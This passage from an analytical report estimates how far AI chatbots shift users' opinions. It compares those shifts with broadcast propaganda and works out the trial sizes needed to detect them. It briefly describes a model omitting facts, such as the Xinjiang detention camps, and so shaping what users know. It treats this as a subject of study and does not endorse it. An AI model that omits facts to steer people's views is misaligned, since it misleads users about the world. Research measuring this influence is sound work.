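The formula gives the shift just after the latest conversation, when it is largest. With one conversation a month and r at 0.4, the shift is 0.83 points at that moment but averages about 0.55 over the month. The difference is greater when conversations are rare. The views of someone who asks about Xinjiang once a year are shifted by 3.5 points just after reading the answer, but by only about 0.7 points on a typical day. A survey on a random date would therefore find smaller effects than those in the table.

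The formula ignores both the repetition between answers and the user's distance from the model's position, which limits how far agreement can move them. If a user starts at 40 and the model's answers express a position of 45, agreeing with it completely moves them only 5 points. They could shift by 5.7 points, the high estimate per person for contested values, only if the answers pushed them past the model's position.

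Exposure may also be concentrated in a few people. Suppose 2% of adults have five conversations a month, instead of 10% having one. If the effects add up, the average national shift is the same, but each of those people moves about five times as far. If the effects overlap, the national shift is smaller.

Heavy users may be harder to move, too. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use is also higher among people who describe themselves as very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%). Only 1% of people say AI is their main source of news. This suggests a lower d for political news, but not necessarily for family advice.

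Users can pass a view on to friends who never use the chatbot. If each user persuades two friends to move a tenth as far (invented numbers), the national shift rises by a fifth. Turning 0.08 points into a large effect would take much more persuasion than that. The formula leaves out this spread, which would be larger if many of the users are teachers or journalists.

Omissions are the hardest effect to include in the estimate, because they affect what people know before they affect what people think. Suppose two students ask an AI model about China's policy towards minorities, and only one learns about the detention camps. If neither changes their rating of China that day, d in the formula is zero. A year later, their government proposes an extradition treaty with China, and only the student who knows about the camps sees a reason to object. An opinion survey taken before the proposal would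 have shown no difference between the students, although a question about the camps would have shown a large one.

### How the results compare with broadcasting

Serbian radio in Croatia had a much larger effect than any of the central estimates here. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that reception added 2.26 percentage points to the extreme nationalist vote where it raised listening by 31 points, which implies that listening made a person about 7 points more likely to vote for extreme nationalists. Votes need to be converted before they can be compared with opinions. If views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, raising support from 7% to about 14% takes an average shift of about 10 points. Published effects are probably too large, so halving this gives about 5 points per listener, or about 1.6 points averaged across all residents.

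This is nearly twenty times the central estimate for the American model. About a factor of three comes from exposure, since radio reached an extra 31% of people, while the chatbot estimate assumes 10%. The remaining factor of six comes from radio's larger effect on each person.

Longer exposure, memories of the war and influence between neighbours can explain much of that second difference. The chatbot estimate also subtracts the effect of the likely alternative, while the radio estimate does not.

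NTV in Russia and West German television in East Germany also had larger effects, but the formula fits the East German case poorly because much of that effect probably came from entertainment.

Compared with these results, the central estimate for people who ask a Chinese model about China looks a little high. It would be odd if one answer a year moved people 3.5 points when years of radio moved them about 5. Timing explains part of this, since the 3.5 points apply just after the answer and the radio effect appeared on election day. Most people outside the region also have weaker views about Xinjiang than Croats have about Serbia. Even so, a d of 3 may be too high.

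### When a small average could still matter

A shift of 0.08 points could decide only a very close vote. Suppose opinion on a referendum follows a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 25, and everyone above 50 votes yes. A shift of 1 point then moves about 1.6% of voters past 50, so 0.08 points moves about 0.13%. In a country with 10 million voters, that is about 13,000 people. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin changes by about 26,000 votes, or 0.26 percentage points, and few national votes are that close.

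The high estimate of 1.1 points would change the margin by about 3.5 percentage points, enough to decide many referendums. A shift that large would require a country where many people regularly discuss the question with an American chatbot and have no settled view of it. AI use is high enough in the United Arab Emirates, where 70% of working-age people used AI in March 2026 according to Microsoft, but many of them may hold firm views on religion and family.

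Converting opinions into votes adds more uncertainty. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour across the conditions it tested. Conversations with a persuasive model raised signatures on a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, so behaviour doesn't always move less than opinion. But those models were urging people to sign, whereas a model that answers questions about family life isn't urging anyone to vote.

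The effect on an influential group can also be much larger than the national average. Suppose a country has 50 officials, journalists and academics who write about China, and half of them ask a Chinese model about it every month. With a d of 3 and an r of 0.4, those who ask move 5 points and the group as a whole moves 2.5, more than a hundred times the national average. Specialists know more than most users, so their d is probably lower. But in a country where only a few people write about Xinjiang, an omission in their notes could reach everyone who reads about it.

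### Why the effect is hard to detect

The number of people a trial needs in each group depends on how small the effect is compared with the ordinary spread of opinion. For the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² × (1 − ρ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinions, δ is the effect to detect, and ρ is the correlation between each person's answers before and after the treatment. The last term drops out if the researchers don't ask for people's opinions before the treatment.

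If σ is 25 and δ is 0.5, each group needs about 39,000 people. Two groups of that size would slightly exceed the combined 76,977 participants in all three trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the largest of their kind. If people are also asked for their views beforehand, and those answers have a correlation of 0.9 with their later ones, the number falls to about 7,450 per group, because most of the differences between people were already there at the start.

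A correlation of 0.9 is realistic when people answer twice within half an hour, but probably not when they answer six months apart. At a correlation of 0.7, each group needs about 20,000 people. Many people given a chatbot will also never raise the subject. If only half raise it, the average effect halves and the required sample quadruples.

In the trial by Hewitt and colleagues, about 510 people discussed policy with each model. Even with all the proposals combined and a correlation of 0.9, two models would have to differ by about 2 points for the trial to have a good chance of detecting it. The trial's failure to find a difference between DeepSeek and the American models is therefore almost no evidence about whether an effect of 0.25 or 0.5 points exists.

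The national shift of 0.08 points would be nearly impossible to detect directly. Researchers could offer a chatbot to a random half of the population and survey both halves once, but they would need about 1.4 million people per group. National polls usually have a margin of error of several points, and news events often move opinion by more than 0.08 points.

Large effects are much easier to find, because the required sample size falls with the square of the effect. If one conversation with a Chinese model about Xinjiang produces a 3-point difference, a trial could detect it with about 1,100 people per group, or about 200 per group with a good measurement of their views beforehand.
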